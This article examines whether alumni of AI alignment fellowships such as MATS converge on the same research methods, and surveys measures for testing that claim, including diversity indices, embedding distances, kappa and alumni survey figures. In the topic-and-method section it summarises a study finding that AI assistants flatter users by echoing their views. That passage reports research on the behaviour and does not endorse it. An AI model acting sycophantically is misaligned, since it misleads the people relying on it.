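# Measuring whether alumni of AI alignment training programs converge on the same methods

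## What alignment training programs are and why convergence is suspected

An alignment training program trains people for a fixed period, usually several months, to do research in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend) or in AI safety more broadly. Many of these programs are called fellowships. A participant, or fellow, typically works on one project under an experienced researcher, the mentor, and receives a stipend. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes mentored programs as the most common way into a research role for people from outside the field. The working habits these programs teach will therefore spread widely, and some researchers suspect that the programs teach everyone the same habits.

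### MATS, from one mentor to a hundred

The largest and best-known program, MATS, began in the winter of 2021-22 as a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). MATS then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". The trial had a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, so participants had very little variety of supervision. According to SERI, they spent ten hours a week for six weeks on Hubinger's reading list, and each explained and extended an earlier piece of research from Hubinger's selection. Hubinger then decided who would go on to a two-month research stage, where they worked on problems from Hubinger's own list.

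A year later the cohort (the fellows in one run of a program) numbered 58, with 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. The following winter MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. For the summer of 2026, MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, down from more than three. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. It counts 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 research papers.

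MATS divides its work into seven broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Each track contains streams, which consist of one or a few mentors and the fellows they supervise. The way fellows get projects varies by stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the Anthropic-led stream opens with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit preferences, and they may also pitch their own ideas. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones. Other mentors give fellows more or less freedom. A stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and lets fellows choose their tactics, while one biosecurity mentor lets fellows scope almost any project within or near the stream's themes.

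After that, all fellows follow much the same routine. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, whom MATS employs to keep projects moving. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end of the 10 to 12 weeks. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts have received. In the Anthropic stream, continued funding and mentoring usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

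### The other programs

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, requires the lightest commitment, running part-time and remotely for three months. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects in alignment, governance, security and biosecurity. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work, and anyone can follow its curriculum online. LASR Labs, also in London, takes small teams through one technical project, from conception to publication, in 13 weeks. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, runs for ten weeks, covers governance and technical safety, and accepts people at any career stage. Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley for people moving into full-time safety work or founding an organization. cleverhack notes that it requires no prior experience in the field.

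AI companies run programs too. The Anthropic Fellows Program started as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and now lasts four months. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, working on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities. OpenAI opened a pilot fellowship in September 2026 for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, and says it prefers empirically grounded work.

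At least two programs aim for variety. In its three-month summer fellowship, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) paired alignment researchers with fellows from a wide range of disciplines who had graduate-level research experience. The MATS Residency pays researchers to pursue their own agendas, largely independently, for 6 to 24 months.

### How training could make researchers alike

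Convergence is suspected because of a chain of causes, each of which could be true or false separately. The first is the number of mentors, since fellows have few examples to copy if few people supervise. This was plainly a risk when the whole program had 17 mentors. The later figure of 100 overstates the number of independent examples, because mentors in the Anthropic stream share an application, supervise projects jointly and generally share infrastructure. Some mentors have also worked with a large share of fellows. Neel Nanda, who leads a stream on interpretability (research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings), has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, close to a tenth of everyone who has taken part.

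Ten or twelve weeks also leave little time to learn an unfamiliar technique, find that it does not work and start again. The quickest choice is a technique that the mentor already knows and for which someone nearby has working code. The extension gives fellows more time, but only after they have chosen and begun a project.

The need for a visible result also pushes fellows toward the same methods, because an established technique is more likely than an untested one to produce a paper in a few months. When mentors assessed 56 fellows in MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort, they considered, among other things, whether each fellow could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference (they thought 77% could) or a job offer from an AI company's safety team (41%). MATS also had its alumni grade that cohort's research plans, so people the program had already trained were judging what a good plan looks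 like. Anthropic also wants its fellows to produce something public, such as a paper, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship.

MATS also brings fellows together by providing offices, catered meals and, in Berkeley, housing. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter of 2022-23, has said that the safety organization Apollo Research would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know each other and each other's research there. Such friendships spread techniques, but they can also expose fellows to work far from their mentors', so they might widen a fellow's range of methods as easily as narrow it.

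The last link is employment. MATS tells applicants that people in the Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit safety laboratory) or OpenAI. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25 and 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts of Anthropic's own program received full-time job offers from the company. Some alumni then return as mentors. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a fellow under Hubinger in 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored in both SPAR and MATS. However, MATS also lists about two dozen organizations that have hired its alumni, besides several university groups, though the list does not show how many alumni went to each.

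Every step is plausible, and together they would produce convergence, meaning that alumni's methods or the way they pose problems would grow more similar. But convergence could also appear without any effect from the training. One possible cause is a selection effect, in which the program admits people who are already alike. In practice, applicants to MATS need some tangible research output before they arrive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, and in 2023 the program also expected them to know the material of a standard introductory course on AI safety. Another possible cause is that the mentors of a given cohort offered similar projects. Homogenization is the convergence that the program itself causes, apart from these other effects. People suspect homogenization, but nearly all the easily available facts are about convergence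 in general.

### The open letter and the replies

Criticism of how MATS teaches research goes back at least to the months between its Winter 2022-23 and Summer 2023 cohorts, when *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* appeared. The letter argued that alignment researchers, especially independent ones, need to be unusually good at the philosophy and methodology of science because the field has no settled paradigm. It said that university students learn these things from their advisers by "osmosis" over several years, but that a program of a few months can't rely on this, and that osmosis depends on how good the mentor is. According to the letter, the previous cohort's seminars had barely covered the subject, apart from a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing. The letter called for many more seminars on method and research strategy, and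 complained that newcomers focused too much on large language models.

MATS answered in the comments that it already taught much of this. It said its curriculum aimed at broad knowledge of the literature, depth in executing research, and originality. It had also run workshops on research strategy, and support staff advised fellows one-to-one, separately from the mentors who evaluated them. The letter-writer conceded that MATS seemed to be doing most of what the letter asked for, though outsiders could not see it. Another commenter disputed the letter's premise, arguing that it might be a mistake to judge MATS by whether it produced independent thinkers, because placing alumni at organizations such as Redwood and Anthropic was an explicit part of its mission. MATS agreed that it prepared people for existing organizations, but said that creating new ones was also among its aims.

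MATS's best-known statement about deference came in a response to concerns about "mass movement building." According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo had argued that this would dilute the quality of the field. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Ryan Kidd (2023), now co-executive director of MATS, responded to several versions of the concern, including that fellows might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. He replied that the program told fellows to "download but don't defer." They were meant to absorb a mentor's picture of the problem without taking it on trust. Fellows had to write a plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how their project would help. Seminars included opposing views of alignment, and several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged. Fellows in the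 same stream generally shared an office room, but MATS tried to separate them for housing and discussion groups.

These precautions are sensible, and by taking them the program acknowledged that the danger is real. But the program's description of them doesn't include any measurement of whether fellows became less deferential as a result. One precaution, which Kidd pointed out, is that fellows spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors. This helps against deference to a mentor but does little against agreement among peers, particularly when the peers in the same room work for the same mentor.

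### Whether shared methods are a bad thing

Convergence, if it is happening, is not necessarily a problem, because a field in which everyone used a private method could hardly accumulate results. Two papers from the Winter 2023-24 cohort show what common methods make possible. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, tested three circuits from the literature, a circuit being the part of a neural network that supposedly carries out a given task. It looked for inputs on which the circuit's output differed most from the full model's, and two of the three circuits went wrong even on ordinary inputs from the task they were meant to explain. Such a test needs several results of the same kind. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, used sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking a model's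 internal activity into readable features, as a baseline to show that its new technique did at least as well. In both cases, familiarity with a shared method led to criticism of it or to an alternative.

Another argument for having beginners use known methods is that a supervisor can spot their mistakes. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd describes a common MATS experience as trying "something a decent number of apparent experts consider worthwhile" while learning one subfield well and a dozen others slightly, and considers this good.

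The case against convergence is that little is yet known about which methods work. If a technique has a blind spot, fifty papers that use it share the blind spot, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent studies. Early agreement also tends to become hard to reverse as software, reviewers' expectations and job descriptions develop around the favored approach. The loss is hard to see because an untried approach leaves no failed predictions or visible gaps in the results.

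The discussion under the open letter also raised a dispute over how many approaches the field needs. Despite complaining about method, the letter-writer wanted fewer conceptual approaches to alignment, probably five to seven or even fewer, because resources were scarce and time was short. The letter-writer argued that a portfolio of more than three or four would already cover almost all the complexity of human values. The researcher Adam Shimi had argued that the field needs far more approaches than it has. The reply from MATS fell in between. The program did not endorse "maximizing originality", but the staff member who wrote the reply saw some chance that alignment would require radically new paradigms. MATS later described its aim in choosing mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets". The underlying disagreement is about whether the existing approaches, taken together, are good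 enough to justify concentrating new researchers on them.

### Topic, method and framing

"Working in the same way" can mean at least three things, and a paper that MATS features among its fellows' research helps to distinguish them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023) studies the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they already believe. Tong was the MATS fellow on the paper.

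The topic of a piece of research is the question it is about, and the method is the procedure used to answer that question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied how widespread sycophancy is in assistants trained on human feedback, and whether people's preferences help to cause it. They ran five assistants through four kinds of free-form writing task. They then analyzed existing records of which responses people had preferred, and found that a response matching the user's views was more likely to be preferred. They also optimized responses against a preference model, a system that scores text as a human judge might, and found that this sometimes made them less truthful. Another team could study the same topic with a different method, for instance by training a probe (a small classifier) on a model's internal activations to find out whether they encode the correct answer while the model gives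 the flattering one. A third could apply the same analysis of preference records to a new topic, such as long-windedness.

The framing is the set of assumptions and terms researchers use to pose the problem, including what counts as a result. In this paper, sycophancy is a property of a model, probably caused by the training signal, and a result is a measured tendency across several systems. A psychologist might instead treat flattery as something that happens between a person and a machine over months, and count only a change in the person's beliefs as a result. An economist might look for the cause in competition for users. Either could study sycophancy for years without running the experiments above.

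Confusing these levels leads to bad inferences. MATS reported that 52% of presentations in the Winter 2023-24 cohort featured interpretability, but this figure measures only how many shared a topic. That cohort's interpretability work included the transcoder paper, which trains a wide, sparsely active substitute for one component of a language model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, came from the same cohort and derives formal guarantees about a small model's accuracy from 102 computer-assisted proof strategies. The two papers share a topic but very little method. It is just as easy to read too much into a shared tool. Several of the cohort's papers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, for purposes as different as testing circuits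 and limiting how far training can change a model. Because the measure is standard throughout machine learning, its use in alumni's papers is not evidence of MATS's influence.

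## How convergence in methods can be defined and measured

The suspicion that alumni all use the same methods, as distinct from the same topics or framings, could mean four things. Alumni may be concentrated on a few methods, or their methods may be growing more alike, may resemble their mentors' methods, or may be more alike than they would have been without the program. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own comparison.

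### Four claims and their comparisons

Concentration, where most alumni use the same few methods, is the simplest form of convergence to check. A researcher needs a list of alumni, each person's main method, and a baseline for how concentrated methods normally are. The natural baseline is the mix of methods among alignment researchers who never attended a program. If, for example, most alumni and most of these other researchers rely on the same five methods, the concentration among alumni is not unusual.

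Convergence means that people's methods become more similar over time, so measuring it requires data from at least two dates. Researchers can follow the same people, for instance from the year before admission to two years after the program, or compare successive cohorts as they finish. The two designs can give opposite results, because a program might make the methods within each cohort more similar while admitting a more varied cohort each year. Researchers also have to measure the wider field over the same years, since alumni may be following the same trend as everyone else.

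Measured convergence also depends on whether the unit is the person or the group. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that the range of topics in AI preprints stopped growing around 2017, although it generally rose slightly within organizations. One explanation they offer is that organizations can all broaden into the same topics. Similarly, if all alumni learned the same three new methods after the program, each person would know more methods but the group would become more uniform.

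To establish whether alumni resemble their mentors, a researcher has to compare each alumnus's similarity to their own mentor with their similarity to other mentors in the same cohort and track. Without this comparison, an alumnus would seem to have adopted their mentor's methods when the two merely both study language models. Papers that the mentor co-wrote can't be used as evidence, because they are the mentor's work too. Strong resemblance is also weak evidence of how varied the alumni are as a group. If thirty mentors had thirty different methods and each alumnus copied their mentor exactly, the alumni would be about as varied as the mentors.

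Homogenization is the hardest claim to test because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the program. Testing it requires a comparison group, such as applicants the program almost admitted. Without one, researchers could mistake a selection effect for homogenization. They could also see alumni grow more alike every year and miss that similar people outside the program were converging faster, which would suggest the program slowed the trend.

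### Measures that count categories

Most measures of diversity start from categories. Suppose a researcher has sorted alumni by their main method, and pᵢ is the share of alumni who use method i. The effective number of categories is

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two alumni, drawn at random with replacement, use the same method. When that probability is one in four, the group is as concentrated as one split equally among four methods, so D, the effective number of methods, is 4. If five of ten alumni train probes and the other five each use a method nobody else uses, the sum is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.3, so D is about 3.3, although the group uses six methods.

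Shannon entropy uses the same shares differently:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Shannon entropy, H, measures how uncertain an observer would be about the method of an alumnus picked at random. It is zero if everyone uses the same method and highest if all methods are equally common. Raising e to the power H gives another effective number of methods, which gives rare methods more weight than D does. For the ten alumni it is 4.5, while D is 3.3 and the plain count is six. All three correctly describe the same group, so a comparison between two groups must use the same formula for both. If D falls while the plain count stays the same, the group still uses as many methods, but its alumni have become more concentrated in the popular ones.

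As van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, the entropy version expresses the diversity of a whole population as the average diversity within its groups multiplied by the diversity between them, which makes it relevant to mentor resemblance. If alumni effectively use twelve methods in all and the average stream effectively uses three, the between-stream diversity is four, equivalent to four streams with no methods in common. A between-stream diversity close to 1 would mean that every stream contained nearly the program's full range of methods, so knowing a person's mentor would hardly help in guessing their method.

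Both formulas treat any two categories as equally different. Training a probe and training a sparse autoencoder are close relatives, though, and neither has much in common with drafting a treaty. Rao-Stirling diversity takes this into account:

Δ = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of different categories

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is the average distance between the methods of two alumni picked at random. When every distance is 1, the result equals 1 minus the sum of squared shares, which is a restatement of D.

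The formula doesn't fix the distances, so researchers have to choose them. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) took them from the positions of journals on a two-dimensional map, whereas Klinger and colleagues calculated them from how often two topics appeared in the same article. Researchers also disagree about what the index covers. They often divide diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly people are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) argues that the formula can't cover all three because it has only two factors, one for disparity and one that mixes variety with balance. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* applied the same three concepts to the publications of research centers that bring together scientists from different fields,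 and used seven measures side by side.

Van Dam's own objection is that distances between pairs miss the pattern of overlap. The paper's example concerns industries and the occupations they employ, but it also works for two groups of three fellows who use three tools each. In the first group, all three fellows share one tool and nothing else. In the second, each pair of fellows shares a different tool. Any two fellows in either group have one tool in common out of the five they use between them, so the Rao-Stirling index is the same for both groups. Van Dam's alternative measure, though mathematically sound, rates the first group as more diverse because it uses seven tools in total and the second uses only six. Critics of training programs who fear shared blind spots should rank the groups the other way round, because a flaw in the first group's common tool would affect all three fellows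 at once.

### Measures that compare texts

Categories take a lot of labor to assign, so a cheaper approach is to compare the texts of alumni's papers directly. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar content usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n texts,

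mean pairwise distance = 1 − the average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

A falling value suggests that the texts are growing more alike, but it does not show in what respect. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which found that comments by conservative users of the Reddit forum r/AskConservatives became more alike after late 2022 than expected from their earlier trend, while comments by liberal users of a second forum changed far less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed all information about topic, author and date. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they cut the same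 20,000 comments to different lengths, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference between the groups was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Alumni's papers are open to the same error. Workshop papers are shorter than conference papers, so a cohort that switched from one to the other could seem to converge or diverge without changing its methods. Repeating the analysis with other statistical designs would not reveal the problem. Liu's original result had held up under several designs, all of which used the same faulty measure. Correcting the measure also has risks. A common correction is to subtract the average vector from every text's vector and rescale what remains. Liu and Shu applied it to a well-known experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced more similar stories, and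 the sign of the effect reversed.

Shared subject matter is another problem. Liu and Shu studied 30 political events and found that comments from different discussion threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. Comments within a single thread did not become more alike, which suggests that people were discussing the same news but not in the same way. Similarly, the release of a much-studied model could make a year's alignment papers look alike whatever methods they used. Comparing only the methods sections, cut to equal length, would reduce both problems, although the names of models and datasets would remain.

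In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built collections of texts with known levels of diversity and tested whether 21 measures ranked them correctly. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the true ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi score was one of the better alternatives. It extends the effective number to texts without categories by applying the entropy formula to a table of similarities. No measure was reliable on all three components of diversity in real text, and some results changed with the embedding model. The tests used collections of 10,000 sentences, so it is unclear how any of these measures would perform on the few dozen full-length papers that a cohort produces.

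A measure of spread is more informative with a reference group. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compared papers that used AI with other papers in the same disciplines, and found that batches of AI-using papers were 4.63% less spread out in the embedding space. A similar comparison between alumni and other alignment researchers would test whether alumni's methods are more concentrated. It would not show that a program caused any difference, because people who choose to apply may differ from those who don't.

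The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the mixes of two groups. If P is the mix of methods among alumni, Q the mix in the wider field and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all methods. The result is 0 when the two groups have the same mix and 1 when they have no method in common.

*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, by Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, used Jensen-Shannon divergence and entropy to compare three computational linguistics conferences over almost three decades. (The paper says this divergence has no upper limit, which is wrong.) Software sorted the words of some 12,500 papers into topics. Entropy generally rose, so each conference was covering a wider range of topics, though ACL's range narrowed again in the last eight years. Over the full period, the divergence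 between the conferences fell. They were becoming broader and more alike at the same time, so evidence that alumni use many methods cannot rule out convergence between programs, or between alumni and the rest of the field.

Comparing alumni with the wider field also requires deciding where the field ends. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, narrowed 102,329 papers from twelve conferences to a possible baseline of 6,442 on AI safety or ethics, 2,874 of them purely on safety by their keywords. They left out preprints, so an alumnus's preprint or blog post would have no counterpart in the baseline. A researcher would also have to remove any conference papers that alumni wrote, or the alumni would partly be compared with themselves. Even then, a falling divergence would not show whether alumni were adopting the field's methods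 or the field was adopting theirs.

### A worked example: MATS tracks in Winter 2024-25

MATS has published counts by track of the mentor applicants, accepted mentors, and fellows for its Winter 2024-25 cohort. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors, but their counts by track add up to 86.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
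| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 77 |
| Effective number (squared shares) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

"Agency" covers theoretical work on how ideal agents behave, interact and can be aligned with one another. The squares of the fellows' five counts add up to 1,353. Dividing the square of the total, 5,929, by 1,353 gives 4.4. The maximum with five tracks is 5, so all three groups are spread quite evenly across the tracks, the fellows slightly less so than the others.

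The fall from 4.8 to 4.4 does not support the conclusion that the program narrowed its researchers' methods, because it measures tracks, which MATS calls coarse-grained. The 18 interpretability fellows might all have trained sparse autoencoders, or each might have used a different technique. Fellows in different tracks can also share a method, for example by fine-tuning a model to misbehave and then studying the result. The same track counts could have occurred with any effective number of methods from 1 to 77.

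MATS sorted fellows by their mentor's track, so the counts for fellows don't measure which methods the fellows themselves used. A fellow who ignored the mentor and invented a new technique would be counted the same way as one who copied the mentor. The change between the second and third columns comes from the number of places per mentor. Six governance mentors had eight fellows, or 1.3 each, while seven interpretability mentors had 18, or 2.6 each. MATS set these numbers based partly on advisers' ratings. The fall therefore reflects mentor supply, meaning the mix of mentors and projects on offer.

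None of the four claims can be tested with these columns. They describe different people at about the same time, so they cannot show change over time. They also do not record anyone's methods. The only people in them from outside the program are applicants who did not become mentors, and they cannot serve as a comparison group for fellows. The differences are also small. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mentor applicants and the fellows is 0.02, and random samples of 86 and 77 people from the same distribution would average about 0.018.

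### Choosing the categories

The direction of a result can depend on how a researcher groups the same research into categories, even when each grouping is defensible. Merging oversight and control, evaluations, and interpretability into a single technical category gives effective numbers of 2.1 for mentor applicants, 1.9 for accepted mentors and 1.6 for fellows, a much steeper fall than before the merge. Keeping those tracks separate but merging interpretability with agency, on the grounds that both are attempts to explain how minds work, gives 3.3, 3.7 and 3.5, which makes the fellows more varied than the applicants.

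Rao-Stirling diversity has the same problem, because it replaces a choice of categories with a choice of distances. If all tracks are equally far apart, the index falls from 0.79 for the mentor applicants to 0.77 for the fellows, a drop of about 2%. If the three technical tracks are 0.3 apart and every other pair is 1 apart, it falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a drop of 16%. The 0.3 is invented for illustration, but a real figure would also depend on someone's judgment of what makes two methods similar.

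The choice of formula can matter as much. Klinger and colleagues compared AI research at companies with research elsewhere, using three families of measures with three settings each. After they adjusted for the number of papers an organization published, company research was narrower on every measure that accounted for each topic's share. The results were weaker on a measure that considers only how different the topics are from one another, and some had the opposite sign. The best protection is to fix the categories and formula before looking at the data, then publish results for at least one coarser and one finer set of categories.

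### Small samples

Small samples tend to look more concentrated than the populations they come from. In a random sample of n people from a large population, the sum of squared shares exceeds the population's sum, S, by (1 − S)/n on average. A population spread evenly over five tracks has a sum of 0.2 and an effective number of 5. Samples of 38 people from it would have an average sum of 0.221, or an effective number of 4.5. The 38 accepted mentors had an effective number of 4.7, so they were spread more evenly than a typical sample from that population.

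One correction is to use the probability that two *different* people fall into the same category. With nᵢ people in each category and n in total, this is the sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1), divided by n(n − 1). The effective numbers of tracks then become 5.0 for mentor applicants, 5.2 for accepted mentors and 4.6 for fellows, which reverses the order of the applicants and the accepted mentors. A value can exceed the actual number of tracks, which is five, because the corrected figure is an estimate and may be above or below the true value. The correction matters little for describing this one cohort, but it matters a great deal for drawing conclusions about MATS in general or comparing an early cohort of 58 fellows with a later one of 120.

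Klinger and colleagues dealt with unequal sizes by drawing 1,000 articles at random from each body of research, measuring the diversity of each sample, and repeating this 30 times. The same procedure would work for alumni, with an analyst repeatedly drawing equal numbers at random from every cohort and comparing the average diversity. But even 77 fellows are not 77 independent observations. The median fellow in that cohort was due to share a mentor with two others, and the mentor may decide which method all three use. A careful analysis would therefore draw whole streams at random, which widens the margin of error.

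### Papers with several alumni as authors

Fellows often write papers together, which further complicates the count. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten alumni, the five who train probes wrote one joint paper and the other five each wrote one alone. A researcher who counts people finds that half the group uses probes and that the effective number of methods is 3.3, while one who counts papers finds six papers with six methods, for an effective number of 6. Joint papers can also inflate measures of text similarity. If the joint paper is entered once for each of its authors, ten of the 45 pairs compare the paper with itself and have a cosine of exactly 1.

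Counting people suits questions about which methods alumni have learned, and counting papers suits questions about how far the published evidence rests on one technique. When counting papers, a researcher can give each of a paper's k alumni authors a credit of 1/k, so that the credits add up to one paper. One person may also write many papers and so be counted many times. Liu and Shu faced this problem with prolific Reddit users, and in one version of their analysis they averaged all of an author's comments in a month into a single vector. A mentor who co-writes papers with dozens of fellows has a similar effect on alumni data, and an analysis that leaves out one mentor at a time would show how much the result depends on any one of them.

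### Coders who disagree

All the measures that use categories depend on someone's reading of the papers. Many papers combine methods, and a paper that trains a probe in order to evaluate a model for deception could go under interpretability or under evaluations. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same papers separately and to calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

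κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at the same rates as in their own coding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The correction for chance agreement is large when a method is rare. Suppose two coders mark which of 100 papers use probes. Each marks ten papers, but only five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of papers. Kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is poor for a label that the whole analysis might depend on.

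Published agreement figures need checking for the same reason. Roytburg and Miller had two annotators judge 120 decisions about whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the two agreed on 111. The language model that did the final filtering agreed with one annotator on 109 and with the other on 113. The paper reports a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but that is exactly 111 divided by 120, so it appears to be raw agreement with no correction for chance. Deciding whether a paper is about AI safety or ethics is also easier than deciding which of twenty methods it mainly uses, so agreement is likely to be lower in a study of alumni's methods. Roytburg and Miller also warn that dividing the field differently could have changed their results, which is possible even when kappa is high.

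Careless coding errors usually obscure a real difference between alumni and other researchers, because they affect both groups equally. Systematic errors can create a false difference, for instance if a coder is quicker to label a paper as interpretability after seeing that an author attended MATS. Removing names and acknowledgments before coding would prevent this. At least one coder should also come from outside the programs, since two MATS alumni might agree on nearly every paper because the program taught them the same distinctions.

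## Alumni surveys and career records

Surveying alumni about their careers or looking up where they work takes far less labor than coding their papers. Programs collect this information mainly to learn whether fellows find jobs and publish, so there are many figures on employment and contacts but very few on methods. Most of the figures give only indirect evidence about convergence, by showing which people and workplaces alumni have in common.

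### The 2024 MATS survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and it published the results that October. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those cohorts. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent worked on AI capabilities.

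The 78% in alignment work were spread across a very broad field. One respondent was working on the theory of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and another was founding a company with a safety product. Respondents' plans ranged from AI policy in the US government to applying game theory to safety. MATS noted that interest in interpretability was common among those who planned to stay in research, but gave no count.

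The figures on contacts are more relevant, because methods spread from person to person. Through MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser. Mentorship was rated the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value by 72% of respondents, and 82% rated their peers this way. If peers influence methods as much as these ratings suggest, comparing alumni only with their mentors would miss much of the program's effect. Researchers would also need to check whether fellows from the same cohort with different mentors use more similar methods than fellows from different cohorts do. However, respondents may value their peers for other reasons, such as friendship or encouragement.

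MATS also found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. This suggests also testing whether fellows who spent more hours with a mentor use methods closer to that mentor's, as they should if mentors pass on their methods.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place. Writing for the same readers could lead authors to frame their work more similarly, since they learn what those readers consider a result. Seventy-eight percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If they are right, the program could change the field's mix of methods without changing any fellow's methods, by enabling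 the people it admits to publish more.

### Later surveys and retention figures

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, from cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. (A number ending in .1 means the extension phase of a cohort.) The respondents were a little over a quarter of the roughly 450 people who had taken part in the program by then. The survey covered employers, publications, funding and how MATS had helped.

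The employment results are hard to use. MATS broke down 106 of the responses by the latest cohort each person had attended. In each group, 83-100% of respondents were at an "AI safety org" and 50-100% were at a "frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. Among those whose latest cohort was 8.1, the shares were 94% and 100%, so the two categories must overlap, perhaps because safety researchers at AI companies count in both. MATS's commentary gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50-80% or more. The table doesn't show how many alumni share an employer, or whether alumni at the same company do related work.

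The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Thirty-two respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that respondents had named skills less often than connections and credentials. This is true only if the other categories are added together, since skills were the most common single answer. Only 32 people reported gaining skills, and their answers do not identify which ones, so they cannot show whether these people learned the same methods.

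The two surveys can't establish a trend either. The later one covered more cohorts and had a lower response rate, and its published results don't track individuals across the two surveys.

MATS has also given several figures for the share of its alumni who remain in the field. When it opened applications for cohort 9.0, it reported 80% of those who had graduated before 2025. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave about 80% without that restriction. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of all 446 fellows to date had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but then explained that some were independent researchers living on grants. An earlier version of the program's homepage, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, counted more than 527 participants and also gave 80%. The later version, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, counts 631 and gives 75%.

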